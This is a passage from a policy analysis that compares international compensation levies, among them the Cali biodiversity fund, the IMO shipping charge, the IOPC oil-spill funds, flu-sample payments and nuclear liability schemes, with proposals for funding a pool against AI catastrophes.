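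A small share of the companies would provide much of the money. With full participation, the 100 largest payers would contribute 27.6 percent of the total, and two industries, pharmaceuticals and information and AI, would contribute 51 percent. With realistic participation, pharmaceuticals would contribute about half, and the share from information and AI would fall from 25 to 11 percent. Small companies would contribute little, so doubling all three thresholds would exempt 43.5 percent of the companies but reduce the fund's income by only 7.4 percent. This suggests that an AI levy could also exempt small developers without losing much income.

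The $929 million is much less certain than the range implies. The probabilities of joining come from research on other voluntary schemes, and Makowska-Curran acknowledges that no data exist on whether companies will pay into a fund like this one. Many companies that would sign a sustainability pledge might refuse to pay 0.1 percent of their revenue every year. She also models a slow start, in which participation in 2026 is a tenth of its eventual level and rises steadily until 2035. Even with that slow start, the fund would receive about $93 million in its first year.

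### What the fund has received

The fund received $1,000 in 2025, all from TierraViva AI, a small British company, according to *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) by the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, the UN office that holds the fund's money. After $6.95 in interest and a $10 administration fee, the year-end balance was $996.95.

The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* reports that the fund had received $7,085 by October 2026, including $5,000 from Prozomix, another British company, and $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM. Asianet Newsable reports that by 10 November five small companies had paid a total of $10,588, and no major pharmaceutical, agricultural or biotechnology company had paid. The November total is about 1/8,800 of the slow-start estimate for 2026.

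The shortage has also held back the fund's administration. The fund was supposed to pay for its own operations, but the Cali Fund's *MPTF Office Generic Annual Narrative Report* (2026) explains that the fund could not set up its permanent secretariat in 2025 because it lacked resources. Staff on partial loan from the convention's secretariat did the work instead. A pool that relies on voluntary payments therefore needs separate start-up money, or it may lack the staff to persuade contributors to pay.

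Governments had planned to settle the rules at their October 2026 summit in Yerevan, Armenia. According to *Cop17*, a report in the Swedish environmental magazine Miljö & Utveckling, they confirmed the recommended rates of 1 percent and 0.1 percent but left other questions for their next summit, in 2028. Asianet Newsable reports that the open questions include which companies should pay, how to calculate their contributions and how to distribute the money.

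Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told the AFP news agency that the small sum is not enough to show whether the mechanism has succeeded or failed. Voluntary schemes tend to start slowly, because joining becomes more attractive once well-known companies have joined. But some large companies have to go first, and none did in the fund's first 20 months.

### Why companies have not paid

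Landry also gave the simplest explanation, which is that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Suppose that 100 companies could each pay $1 million, and that every $1 million spent on conservation brings the group $3 million in benefits, shared equally. If they all pay, each gets $3 million in benefits. But each company gets back only $30,000 from its own payment, so it does best by keeping its money and benefiting from what the others pay for, which economists call free-riding, and if they all reason this way, nobody pays.

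A law could solve this by making everyone pay. Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country has legislation to encourage contributions or is discussing any. When governments created the fund, the campaigner Catalina Gonda accused rich countries of blocking mandatory contributions, as quoted in Scoop's *Decisions On Climate-Biodiversity Alignment & Indigenous Rights Welcomed*. Martin Quaas, an economist at Leipzig University, tells Schmidt in *Das Geschäft mit der DNA der Natur* that the voluntary payments are the fund's most obvious design fault.

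The companies give other reasons. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations told AFP that the mechanism overlaps with existing law and relies on wrong assumptions about how researchers use genetic data to discover medicines. The mechanism does overlap with some national laws. Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their own benefit-sharing laws to genetic data, Makowska-Curran notes, so a company that pays the fund could receive a second demand from one of these countries. The decision invites countries to align their laws with the fund but does not require them to.

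The complaint about wrong assumptions is partly justified too, because the charge applies to all of a company's revenue or profit, even if only a few of its products depended on genetic data. Some governments and organisations have suggested charging only for those products. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2026), a note by the treaty's secretariat, records the reply that this would mean tracking sequences from database to product, which the convention's members had already agreed is not practical. The narrower charge would also give companies another way to avoid paying. IDDRI points out that they can already easily claim not to use the data at all.

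These objections may be sincere, and Jens Freitag of the DSI Scientific Network told Schmidt that some companies are willing to pay. A few of them probably would if governments settled the rules and the certificates were recognised everywhere. But companies would still have an incentive to free-ride even if governments dealt with every other complaint.

### How a formula moves money between regions

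Companies also want safeguards on how the fund spends their money, according to Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India. Governments have not yet agreed on a formula for dividing it, and Makowska-Curran's calculations show why that is hard. She looked at the half of the money not reserved for indigenous peoples and local communities, about $464 million a year in her realistic case, and tested three criteria from the decision:

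- how rich a country is in biodiversity
- how much of the genetic data came from there
- how much help it needs to pay for conservation

| What the formula counts | Share to Western Europe and other mostly rich countries | Share to Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data only | 47.8% | 6.4% |
| Need only | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| All three criteria equally | 9.5% | 31.6% |

The origin criterion was meant to reward the countries whose plants and animals the data came from, but in practice it mostly rewards countries with well-equipped laboratories. Only about 15 percent of sequences in the main public databases carry a country label, and Canada accounts for 29 percent of the labelled ones. Makowska-Curran finds that using the logarithm of the number of sequences, which shrinks the gap between large and small counts, would cut the rich group's share in the first row from 47.8 to 16 percent.

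How a formula combines the criteria also matters. Suppose one country scores 0.9 for biodiversity, 0.9 for origin and 0.01 for need, while another scores 0.5 on all three. If the formula averages the scores, the first country gets more, with 0.60 against 0.50. If it multiplies them and takes the cube root, the first country gets less, because its very low score for need reduces its result to 0.20. In Makowska-Curran's calculations, switching from adding to multiplying cuts the rich group's share by either 13.3 or only 1.9 percentage points, depending on how she first puts the three measures on a common scale.

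These choices would determine whether 33 countries are net payers or net recipients. Canada would gain about $2 million a year under equal weights and $131 million if only origin counted, though the data probably understate what its companies would pay. Delegates therefore have good reason to fight over these choices, even though they look technical. An AI pool that divided research grants by past publications would create a similar problem, because most of the money would go to countries that already have strong AI laboratories.

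### A compulsory charge on ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, has tried to make the industry pay by law. Its Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gases a ship emits per unit of energy it uses, and tighten the limits between 2028 and 2035. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that there would be two limits, one stricter than the other. A ship that missed either would have to buy "remedial units", at a cost that depends on which limits it missed.

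Suppose the limits are 80 and 70 and a ship emits 90. It would pay a higher price for the 10 points above the looser limit and a lower price for the 10 points between the two limits. At 75 it would pay only the lower price, on 5 points, and at 70 it would owe nothing. The money would go into a net-zero fund to reward low-emission ships and help poorer countries with the transition.

This charge gives shipowners a reason to pollute less, just as a risk-priced fee would give AI developers a reason to reduce risk. The fund's income therefore falls as ships become cleaner. Island nations had called for a flat levy on shipping emissions, which would have charged cleaner ships too.

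### How the vote was blocked

The IMO approved the framework in April 2025 and met in October to adopt it formally. The framework would amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, so adoption requires two-thirds of the treaty's members that are present and voting, not counting abstentions. A vote of 60 to 30 would pass, but if one of the 60 abstained, the amendment would fail because 59 is less than two-thirds of 89. Postponing the decision takes only a simple majority.

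Members postponed the decision for a year without voting on adoption. President Trump had threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour, according to *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*, another AFP report, in The Straits Times. He wrote that the United States would "NOT stand for this Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping". Saudi Arabia and Russia also opposed the plan. Under the two-thirds rule, such threats can work by making some supporters nervous enough to abstain, even if nobody changes their mind about the policy.

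The members met again in London but still could not agree, and on 4 December 2026 they postponed adoption until October 2027, Arab News reported. Most countries supported the framework's main design, including the two limits and the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The institute is an environmental research group that wants the framework adopted, but Carbon Brief also lists the European Union, China and Brazil among the supporters.

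The members approved a weaker text as a basis for further talks. It would begin with a single limit, which they have yet to set, and ships would not have to comply before 2030. It would also let shipping companies invest in projects to decarbonise shipping instead of paying into a fund, and keep the returns, so a company could profit from missing its target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that most of the money would go to projects that attract investors anyway, and that small island states would be the last to benefit.

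The investment option would at least address one of the industry's worries. A maritime source told AFP that shipping companies strongly doubt that the IMO could handle money on a worldwide scale. The source was anonymous and spoke shortly before the London meeting, so this is weak evidence of what shipowners in general think. The main shipping associations publicly asked for a "practical, effective and fit-for-purpose" set of rules. Still, the doubt is reasonable, since writing rules for ships differs from distributing large sums of money. Moving the money to a more experienced manager could address that doubt without letting each company invest its own contribution.

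### How much of this applies to AI

In both cases, governments agreed on a broad plan before settling who would pay and on what terms, and they asked identifiable companies to bear costs while much of the world shared the benefits. Companies declined to pay into the Cali Fund and faced no penalty. In shipping, a group of governments stopped the charge before any company had to decide whether to pay. The voluntary levy was easy to agree on but raised almost nothing, while the compulsory one, which might have raised a great deal, was not adopted. Two cases do not prove that every levy faces this trade-off. Oil importers, for example, already pay a compulsory international levy for tanker spills.

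Free-riding might be easier to overcome in AI because there are few frontier developers. A drug company can skip the Cali Fund without anyone noticing, since thousands of others have done the same. A handful of AI developers could sign a contract that takes effect only when all of them have joined, as in Bova and colleagues' model of the Windfall Clause. But any one of them could block the agreement by refusing to sign, and a company founded later would not be bound by it.

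AI developers also have more at stake than drug companies do. A drug company loses little if a forest disappears after its genes are in a database, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin the developers themselves. Each developer would therefore gain more from joint spending on prevention, but would still prefer its rivals to pay for it.

Developers would also find it harder to deny that they owe the charge. A company can hardly hide the fact that it sells access to a frontier model, whereas a cosmetics company can claim that it doesn't use genetic data. However, the dispute over whole-company revenue would return for developers such as Google that earn most of their money from other products.

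American opposition is probably the greatest obstacle, and it would matter more for AI than for shipping because most of the payers would be American. Other countries could still charge for sales in their own markets, much as members of MARPOL, the shipping pollution treaty, must apply its rules to ships from non-member countries in their ports. But the threat of sanctions was aimed at the kind of country that would have to collect such a charge. Any group of countries that taxed American AI companies would need to be large or determined enough to withstand retaliation.

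Developers might ask for concessions like those in the other two cases. One modelled on the Cali certificate would promise companies that pay that they will owe less in court after a disaster. That could persuade some to join, but it would bring back moral hazard. One modelled on the shipping investment option would let developers spend their contributions on their own safety research. They could then count work they had already planned, and the pool would have no money for relief. Crediting payments to the pool against similar levies in other countries would be safer. It would remove the risk of paying twice without making accidents cheaper for the company that causes them.

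## Which international levies have raised money, and how?

Companies pay some international levies. Oil importers have paid into a compensation scheme for tanker spills since 1978. Levies on carbon credits have raised money for climate adaptation, levies on air tickets for treating diseases in poorer countries, and levies on flu products for pandemic preparedness. The oil scheme is the most useful precedent for a catastrophe pool because it has faced disasters that cost more than it could pay.

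### Oil that arrives by sea

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay fishers, hotel owners, governments that clean beaches and others who lose money when a tanker spills oil in a member country. The main fund, the 1992 Fund, has 123 member countries, which meet in an assembly to decide how much to raise. A committee of 15 of them approves the settlements that the director may not make alone, according to IOPC Funds' *1992 Fund Financial Review 2024* (2026).

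Under the fund's treaty, any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member country in a year has to pay contributions. Governments report how much each company received, and the fund invoices the companies directly. Oil counts each time a port receives it from a ship, wherever the ship loaded it (IOPC Funds, 2025), so a company can't avoid the charge by changing suppliers.

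The fund sets the rate by dividing the sum it needs by the total number of tonnes. In November 2025, the assembly decided to raise £8 million for administration and smaller claims. Companies received about 1.445 billion tonnes in 2024, so the rate was 0.55 pence a tonne. Levies for three particular spills brought the total to £34.5 million, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings*. The combined rate was about 2.4 pence a tonne.

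A company that received 10 million tonnes in each relevant year would owe about £236,000. Crude costs about $500 a tonne at $70 a barrel, so the charge is less than 0.01% of the price. A company just above the threshold pays on all its oil, which comes to only about £3,500.

The threshold also keeps the number of payers small. The fund invoiced 261 contributors for a total of more than £62 million in 2025, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Companies had paid 99.58 percent of all the 1992 Fund had ever charged them. A staff of 26 runs the scheme for about £5.4 million a year.

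Most of the money is a post-event levy, which the fund charges only after a spill has happened:

1. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship.
2. The 1992 Fund then pays from its general account, up to 4 million SDR (about £4.1 million) for each spill. The SDR is a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies.
3. If the spill costs more, the assembly opens a separate account for it and charges the oil companies, according to how much oil each received in the year before the spill.
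4. After settling every claim, the fund returns what is left, with interest, to the companies that paid.

The third step uses the previous year's oil, so a company can't reduce its bill by importing less after the accident. Refunds can be large. The fund charged companies £118 million for the *Erika*, which sank off France in 1999, and later gave back £51.2 million.

The fund can raise money fairly quickly. The *Marine Honour* spilled about 400 tonnes of fuel oil at Singapore in June 2024, and the first £30 million levied for that spill was due by March 2025. By the end of 2025, the fund had paid about £18 million in compensation for the spill.

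### When a spill costs more than the limit

The shipowner and the 1992 Fund together pay at most 203 million SDR for one spill, or about $284 million at the exchange rate in IOPC Funds' *Claims Information Pack*. The damage has exceeded that limit in at least two accidents.

The *Prestige* broke apart off Spain in November 2002 and spilled more than 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. According to IOPC Funds (2022), Spain's Supreme Court put the pollution damage at €885 million and added €554 million for environmental and moral harm, which the fund does not cover. The shipowner's insurer and the fund together had only €171.5 million available. Claimants in the Spanish case were due 15.22 percent of their awards, according to IOPC Funds' update to member governments, *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025).

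Governments had already agreed in October 2000 to raise the limit by half, from 135 million to 203 million SDR. The ship insurer Steamship Mutual notes that the increase took effect only in November 2003, which was a year too late for victims of the *Prestige*. The case was still open in 2025, when the fund was appealing against a French ruling that it had waited too long to sue the company that had inspected the ship.

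Victims of the *Hebei Spirit* spill did much better. A drifting crane barge struck the tanker off South Korea in December 2007, and people filed 127,483 claims. The courts eventually awarded 432.9 billion won (£295 million), which exceeded the compensation limit of 321.6 billion won (IOPC Funds, 2019). For years nobody knew the final total, and paying early claimants in full could have left too little for later ones, so the fund at first paid only 60 percent of each established loss.

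The South Korean government covered the rest. A special law passed within months of the spill allowed it to pay victims first and then recover what it could from the fund, and required it to meet any losses above the limit (IOPC Funds, 2010). The government was effectively a backstop, and its taxpayers bore a shortfall of about 111 billion won (£76 million). A catastrophe pool with a limit but no backstop would leave its victims in the same position as the *Prestige* claimants.

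Governments also created a Supplementary Fund in 2003, which brings the total available for one spill to about $1 billion. Only 34 countries belong, most of them in Europe, and the fund has never had to pay for a spill. Countries seem to join after they have needed this kind of protection. South Korea, for example, joined after the *Hebei Spirit* accident, according to Riviera's *Korea signs up to the supplementary fund*.

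### Who escapes the oil levy

The scheme depends on governments to report their importers, and some don't. At the end of 2025, 30 members had reports missing, and the Dominican Republic's missing reports went back 26 years. The director may now send invoices based on estimates. The fund can also delay compensation to a government that is two or more years behind with its reports, or whose companies are that far behind with their payments. This applies to claims from public authorities but not to those from fishers and hotel owners, which seems right because they have no control over the reporting.

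Other gaps are political. The United States is only an observer and has its own spill fund, while China's membership covers only Hong Kong. Lloyd's List reports that sanctions have prevented Iran from paying its contributions (*Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*).

Uninsured ships may become a greater problem. The barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago in February 2024 and spilled an estimated 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurer, and investigators still don't know who owned it. By the end of 2025 the fund had paid nearly £5 million in compensation, although no insurer had paid its share. No company in Trinidad and Tobago had received enough oil in 2024 to owe the fund anything, so importers in countries such as India and Japan, which had no connection to the barge, in effect helped to pay for the spill.

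### A share of every carbon credit

The Adaptation Fund helps developing countries prepare for climate change, for example by building sea defences. Governments created it in 2001 and meant to fund it entirely from a share of carbon credits, according to the Scaling Community of Practice's *Mainstreaming Scaling*. The credits came from the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that gave projects in developing countries, such as capturing methane from a landfill, one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions (or the equivalent) avoided.

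The UN collected this levy in carbon credits, so projects never had to send any money. When the UN issued credits for a project, its registry put 2 percent of them in the Adaptation Fund's account and gave the project the rest. The World Bank, as trustee, sold the fund's credits, mainly to European companies that could use them to meet their emission limits. A project that earned 100,000 credits would give up 2,000, which would raise €24,000 at €12 each.

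This made evasion almost impossible, but it left the fund's income dependent on the carbon price. Credits that had sold for more than €10 cost less than €1 by the end of 2012, because there were far too many of them and the European Union had restricted their use. At 40 cents each, the same 2,000 credits would bring in only €800. The fund raised roughly $200 million from credits in all, most of it before the price collapsed, and has since relied mainly on government donations.

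A new carbon market under the Paris Agreement will set aside 5 percent of its credits for the fund. That share would offset a fall in the credit price from €12 to €4.80, but not a fall to €0.40. The fund is to serve only the Paris Agreement once the new share "becomes available", but governments have not settled how to tell when that has happened, according to SLYCAN Trust's *Matters Related to the Adaptation Fund* (2026). In a UN climate decision reproduced by Gender Climate Tracker, governments asked the fund's board to prepare to sell the new credits promptly.

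An AI levy paid in developers' shares, as in Senator Sanders's bill, would have a similar weakness, since an AI disaster could destroy much of the shares' value. A pool that took shares would have to sell them steadily and hold safer assets.

### A charge on plane tickets

Levies on air tickets partly fund Unitaid, an agency in Geneva that helps bring new treatments and tests for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria to poorer countries. Brazil, Chile, France, Norway and the United Kingdom founded it in 2006. France introduced its ticket levy that year, charging from €1 for an economy flight within Europe to €40 for a long-haul seat in business or first class.

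Each country that charges the air-ticket levy does so under its own law, and no treaty requires it. Airlines add the charge to tickets for flights that leave the country, and the government passes some or all of the proceeds to Unitaid. The tax is hard to avoid because it depends on where the plane takes off. The French levy has typically provided around €200 million a year for development, part of which goes to Unitaid.

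Only about ten countries adopted such a levy, among them Chile, South Korea and several African states. Others gave from their ordinary budgets, as Britain did, or gave nothing. Airlines opposed the charge, and countries that depend on tourism had reason to fear losing visitors to neighbours without the levy. A government also gets no special benefit from joining, since Unitaid's work lowers the price of medicines even in countries that never contributed.

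The countries that did join the air-ticket levy kept control of the money. France has capped the amount of ticket-tax revenue that goes to development, so a higher tax on passengers does not necessarily mean more for Unitaid. Governments could do the same with an AI levy collected through national treasuries, unless the earmarking rule covered a fixed share of the proceeds rather than a fixed sum.

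### Paying for access to flu viruses

Vaccine makers need recent samples of flu viruses, which they get through a network of laboratories that the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu, complaining that companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which companies that use the network help pay for it.

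Companies have a combined target of $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when governments negotiated the deal. WHO splits the bill among makers of flu vaccines, medicines and tests according to which sales band their flu products fall into. Since the total is fixed, companies know roughly what they will be asked to pay, but the fund does not grow with the industry, and inflation reduces what it can buy.

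Up to a tenth of the money pays for administration. Of the rest, 70 percent goes to preparedness, such as laboratories and disease surveillance, and 30 percent to a reserve for responding to a pandemic. If companies paid the full $28 million and a tenth went to administration, preparedness would receive $17.6 million a year and the reserve $7.6 million. After ten years without a pandemic, the reserve would hold about $76 million before interest. The fixed split protects the reserve from the steady demand for preparedness grants, though $76 million would cover little of the response to a severe pandemic.

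The framework also secures vaccines in advance. A manufacturer that wants samples signs a binding contract in which it chooses from a list of commitments, such as donating 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine doses as it produces them. In an emergency, these commitments may be worth more than cash, because money can't buy doses that rich countries have already reserved.

The yearly payment has a weaker legal basis because the framework is not a treaty, and WHO relies mainly on companies wanting to keep their access and their reputation. The framework also covers only flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. A company that can build a virus from a published genetic sequence may not need a sample, the same gap the Cali Fund was meant to close.

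The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is supposed to extend the bargain to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, medicines and tests available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. They would also make annual payments. But governments left the rules on sharing pathogens to an annex, which negotiators were due to present in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 countries ratify it. The flu framework is therefore better evidence of what companies will pay for access to pathogens.

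### Why companies pay

These levies are all charged on something that businesses already have to count, and all but one have some way to penalize refusal to pay.

| Levy | What the collector counts | What happens if a payer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker spills | Tonnes of oil unloaded | The company breaks the law, and its government may have to wait for compensation |
| Carbon credits | Credits issued | It cannot refuse, because the registry takes the share first |
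| Air tickets | Passengers departing | The airline breaks national tax law |
| Flu products | Sales of flu products | The company risks its access to virus samples and its reputation |

The flu levy is the exception, since WHO has never had much power to punish companies that pay late. The levy works partly because the sums are modest and the companies deal with WHO regularly.

Having few payers helps a levy raise money, but having few collection points seems to matter more. Millions of passengers pay the ticket levy, but governments deal only with airlines. Thousands of projects earned carbon credits, all through one registry. The Cali Fund has neither advantage, because more than 20,000 companies are eligible and anyone can use the free databases without going through a collection point.

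A fund can also be delayed when the substances it levies are hard to track. A 2010 treaty to create a similar fund for chemical spills has still not taken effect, partly because governments have to track many hazardous substances, whereas the oil funds track crude and heavy fuel oil. The IOPC Funds expect the treaty to take effect in 2027.

Levies differ in what they give payers in return. Flu companies receive samples, and carbon projects receive credits they can sell. Oil importers get much less, because the main direct benefit, limited liability under the treaties, goes to shipowners. The importers pay mainly because they have to. A levy can therefore work without offering its payers much, if enough governments will enforce it.

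The difference in rates is a reason for caution, because one percent of revenue would be more than a hundred times the oil levy as a share of sales. A company that pays 2.4 pence a tonne without complaint might spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists to avoid a one percent charge.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Few companies develop frontier AI, so a levy on them would be cheap to collect, but most of the money would come from one country. The Supplementary Fund had this problem in 2006, when Japan received 31.64 percent of the levied oil. The treaty capped each country's share of contributions at 20 percent, so companies elsewhere paid about 85 percent more per tonne than Japanese ones. Governments could accept this because Japan was not far above the cap. If American developers owed $800 million of a $1 billion AI levy, the same cap would raise the amount owed by all other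 developers from $200 million to $800 million, and they would surely refuse.

The oil funds can also operate without the United States, because an American fund covers spills in American waters. US participation would matter more to an AI pool, since most of its payers are in the United States.

Measuring sales or computing looks feasible, and governments could report each developer's figure to the pool once a year, as they now report oil. From the start, the pool would need the power to send bills based on estimates, a power that the oil funds' members granted only in 2023. A disaster caused by an unknown user of an openly available model would be harder to handle because, as with the *Gulfstream* spill, there would be victims to compensate and nobody to charge. In such cases the oil funds charge the whole industry. Developers might accept that for rare cases, but would object to regularly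 paying for models that other companies had given away.

Computing capacity is the nearest equivalent to the virus samples. Training a frontier model takes a great many advanced chips, and few companies make them or rent them out on that scale. A government could require those suppliers to add the levy to their bills, as airlines add levies to ticket prices, and to stop serving customers who don't pay. This would be the most effective way to enforce a levy, but only countries that control the supply of chips or host large data centres could use it. The most important of these countries, the United States, has opposed the shipping charge.

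Other countries could make payment a condition of selling AI services to their residents. Like the ticket levy, this would face the problem of persuading countries to join. A small country that imposed the condition alone might lose access to the best models. Companies would find it much harder to abandon the European Union or a group of large economies, though these would still have to withstand American retaliation.

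Developers would probably value protection from lawsuits most. Tanker owners' liability is limited, but they must carry insurance up to the limit. They lose this protection if they cause the damage on purpose, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. An AI levy could offer developers a similar limit with both conditions, though recklessness would be difficult to prove against a developer whose engineers disagreed about the danger.

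Even so, limiting AI developers' liability would be an expensive concession. In the oil scheme, importers pay the levy and shipowners get limited liability, whereas AI developers would get it in exchange for their own contributions. If the pool proved too small, victims would bear the shortfall, as they did after the *Prestige* oil spill. Governments should first try making access to chips and markets conditional on payment, which would give developers a reason to contribute without taking anything away from the people they might harm.

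## How large must the pool be, and should it be filled before or after a disaster?

The shipowner's insurer and the oil funds had enough to cover less than a fifth of the pollution costs from a single ship, the *Prestige*. An AI catastrophe could cost far more. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

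### What one percent would raise

The combined AI revenue of the largest developers is hard to establish because companies such as Google bundle AI with other products. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, though half-year figures are usually unaudited. If sales held steady, its annual revenue would be $32.6 billion, and a one percent levy would raise $326 million.

If the largest developers together have AI revenue of $150 billion a year, between four and five times Anthropic's, a 1% levy would bring the pool $1.5 billion a year. The revenue total is an assumption, not a reported figure. Each extra $100 billion of revenue would add $1 billion to the levy.

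| Target | Years to reach it if revenue stays flat | Years if revenue grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $16.3 billion, the most American reactor owners would pay for an accident at one reactor | 11 | 6 |
| $125 billion, the cost of Hurricane Katrina | 84 | 13 |
| $16 trillion, the cost of the pandemic to the United States | 10,667 | 31 |

These figures ignore interest and assume that the pool spends nothing while it fills. If it spent half its income on research and preparedness, the times in the middle column would double. The 31 years in the last row is also unrealistic, because the developers' revenue would by then have to reach about $393 trillion a year, three times what the world produces now.

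A higher rate would help with the hurricane but not with the pandemic. Reaching $125 billion in ten years would take 8.3 percent of revenue, while reaching $16 trillion in the same period would take more than ten times the revenue. A one percent levy could pay for prevention and the first weeks of relief, but someone else would have to pay most of the compensation after a very large disaster.

### What American reactor owners would pay

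The nuclear industry has the same problem, and since 1957 American law has dealt with it by dividing the cost of an accident into layers. The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners responsible for all the damage that courts award to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the money comes from these sources in turn:

1. The plant's own insurance pays up to $500 million.
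2. If that is not enough, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total.
3. A surcharge of 5 percent can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million, which brings the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Above that cap the owners owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether victims get more money. The law doesn't specify where Congress would find it.

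An accident that cost $3 billion would leave $2.5 billion for reactor owners to share, or $26.3 million per reactor. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so payment would run into a second year. Collecting the maximum that owners can owe for an accident would take seven years. The annual limit protects owners from a sudden large bill but may make victims wait.

The bottom layer of insurance has worked well on a small scale. When the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers had $140 million available, and their staff gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs, and the last lawsuit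 ended in 2003. No accident has cost enough to trigger the charge on all reactor owners, so nobody knows how readily they would pay it.

International cover adds very little. Under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, member countries help pay for one another's accidents, but the United States would receive at most about $57 million for an accident on its soil, or 0.35 percent of $16.3 billion. The American government wants its nuclear suppliers to pay the country's contributions to accidents elsewhere, but almost ten years after the convention took effect, the government was still deciding how to divide the cost among them.

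A frontier developer would struggle to buy even as much insurance as the plant has. Munich Re's policy for AI errors, for example, pays at most a tenth of the $500 million. The economics site EconoFact notes that OpenAI reportedly could not buy as much cover as its lawsuits might require, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That money would be of little use to victims if the company had already spent it or owed it to other creditors.

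### How Japan shared the cost of Fukushima

The 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant cost far more than its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), could pay, and estimates of the cost kept rising. *The economic impacts of the Fukushima disaster*, from WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, reports estimates of at most ¥5.8 trillion in 2011 and 2012, ¥11 trillion in 2013 and ¥21.5 trillion later. The government now expects ¥23.4 trillion ($156 billion at 150 yen to the dollar), according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). A pool sized to the first estimates would have held at most a quarter of that amount.

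Japan didn't have a large enough pool, so it borrowed. The government planned a new public body to collect money from TEPCO and other nuclear companies, and gave it special bonds it could cash whenever it needed to pay claims, as Electricity Forum's *TEPCO establishes compensation plan* describes. The state passed money through this body to TEPCO and effectively nationalised the company. Victims therefore did not have to wait for the industry to save enough to compensate them.

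Repayment will take decades. Enerdata reports that a 2016 plan assigned ¥15.9 trillion to TEPCO, ¥3.7 trillion to the other major utilities and ¥240 billion to newer power companies, with TEPCO passing part of its share on to customers. TEPCO's share has since grown to about ¥17 trillion. According to The Japan News' *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan* (2026), the company is supposed to pay ¥500 billion a year. At that rate, repayment would take 34 years. But TEPCO expected to lose ¥641 billion in the year to March 2026, and removing the melted fuel, the hardest part of the clean-up, has barely begun.

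Japan's Board of Audit estimates that the state will recover the money it provided for TEPCO's compensation payments in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, or 15 years later if TEPCO's share price stays where it is. The small Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported the estimate in *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026).

Companies that pay for an accident afterwards also have decades to ask for a reduction. Eleven nuclear companies, including TEPCO, make a yearly contribution towards the Fukushima costs. Matsukubo, in *Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident Compensation*, found that the authorities had cut the contribution for fiscal 2021 by ¥29.3 billion. Matsukubo works for a campaign group, but the risk of such reductions is plausible, because voters think less about a disaster as the years pass while the companies still see the charge in their accounts.

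The American cap might also have been too low for such an accident. The Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one American site released radiation, as three did at Fukushima, the owners would pay up to $47.8 billion, because the shared charge would apply three times. It cites media reports that damage to the public in Japan exceeded $90 billion.

### Proposals for AI

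*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee schemes like those that repay depositors when a bank fails. It focuses mainly on harm that nobody could have foreseen, since courts often can't hold a company responsible for it. In June 2025, for example, the Tokyo High Court overturned an order that four former TEPCO executives pay ¥13 trillion, because they could not reasonably have predicted the tsunami that caused the Fukushima nuclear accident, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*.

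Under an AI guarantee scheme, victims could claim compensation without winning a lawsuit, but would give up the right to sue if they accepted an award. AI companies would have to join, because otherwise the least reliable ones would be the most eager to join. They would pay in advance into separate funds for different industries. Riskier companies would pay more, and users and taxpayers would pay nothing.

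Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought a charge after a disaster would probably be unnecessary because they considered a crisis very unlikely to empty the funds, though they said this might change. Their scheme therefore suits frequent, moderate losses better than catastrophes. Separate funds for each industry would also be a weakness if one faulty model harmed hospitals, banks and power companies at once, since the hospital fund could run out while others still had money.

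Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, would collect the money after a disaster. Under his Lawfare proposal for joint liability, which he calls shared residual liability, competitors would cover whatever the responsible developer could not pay, each in proportion to how risky it is. The proposal borrows from the American funds through which insurers cover a failed insurer's unpaid claims.

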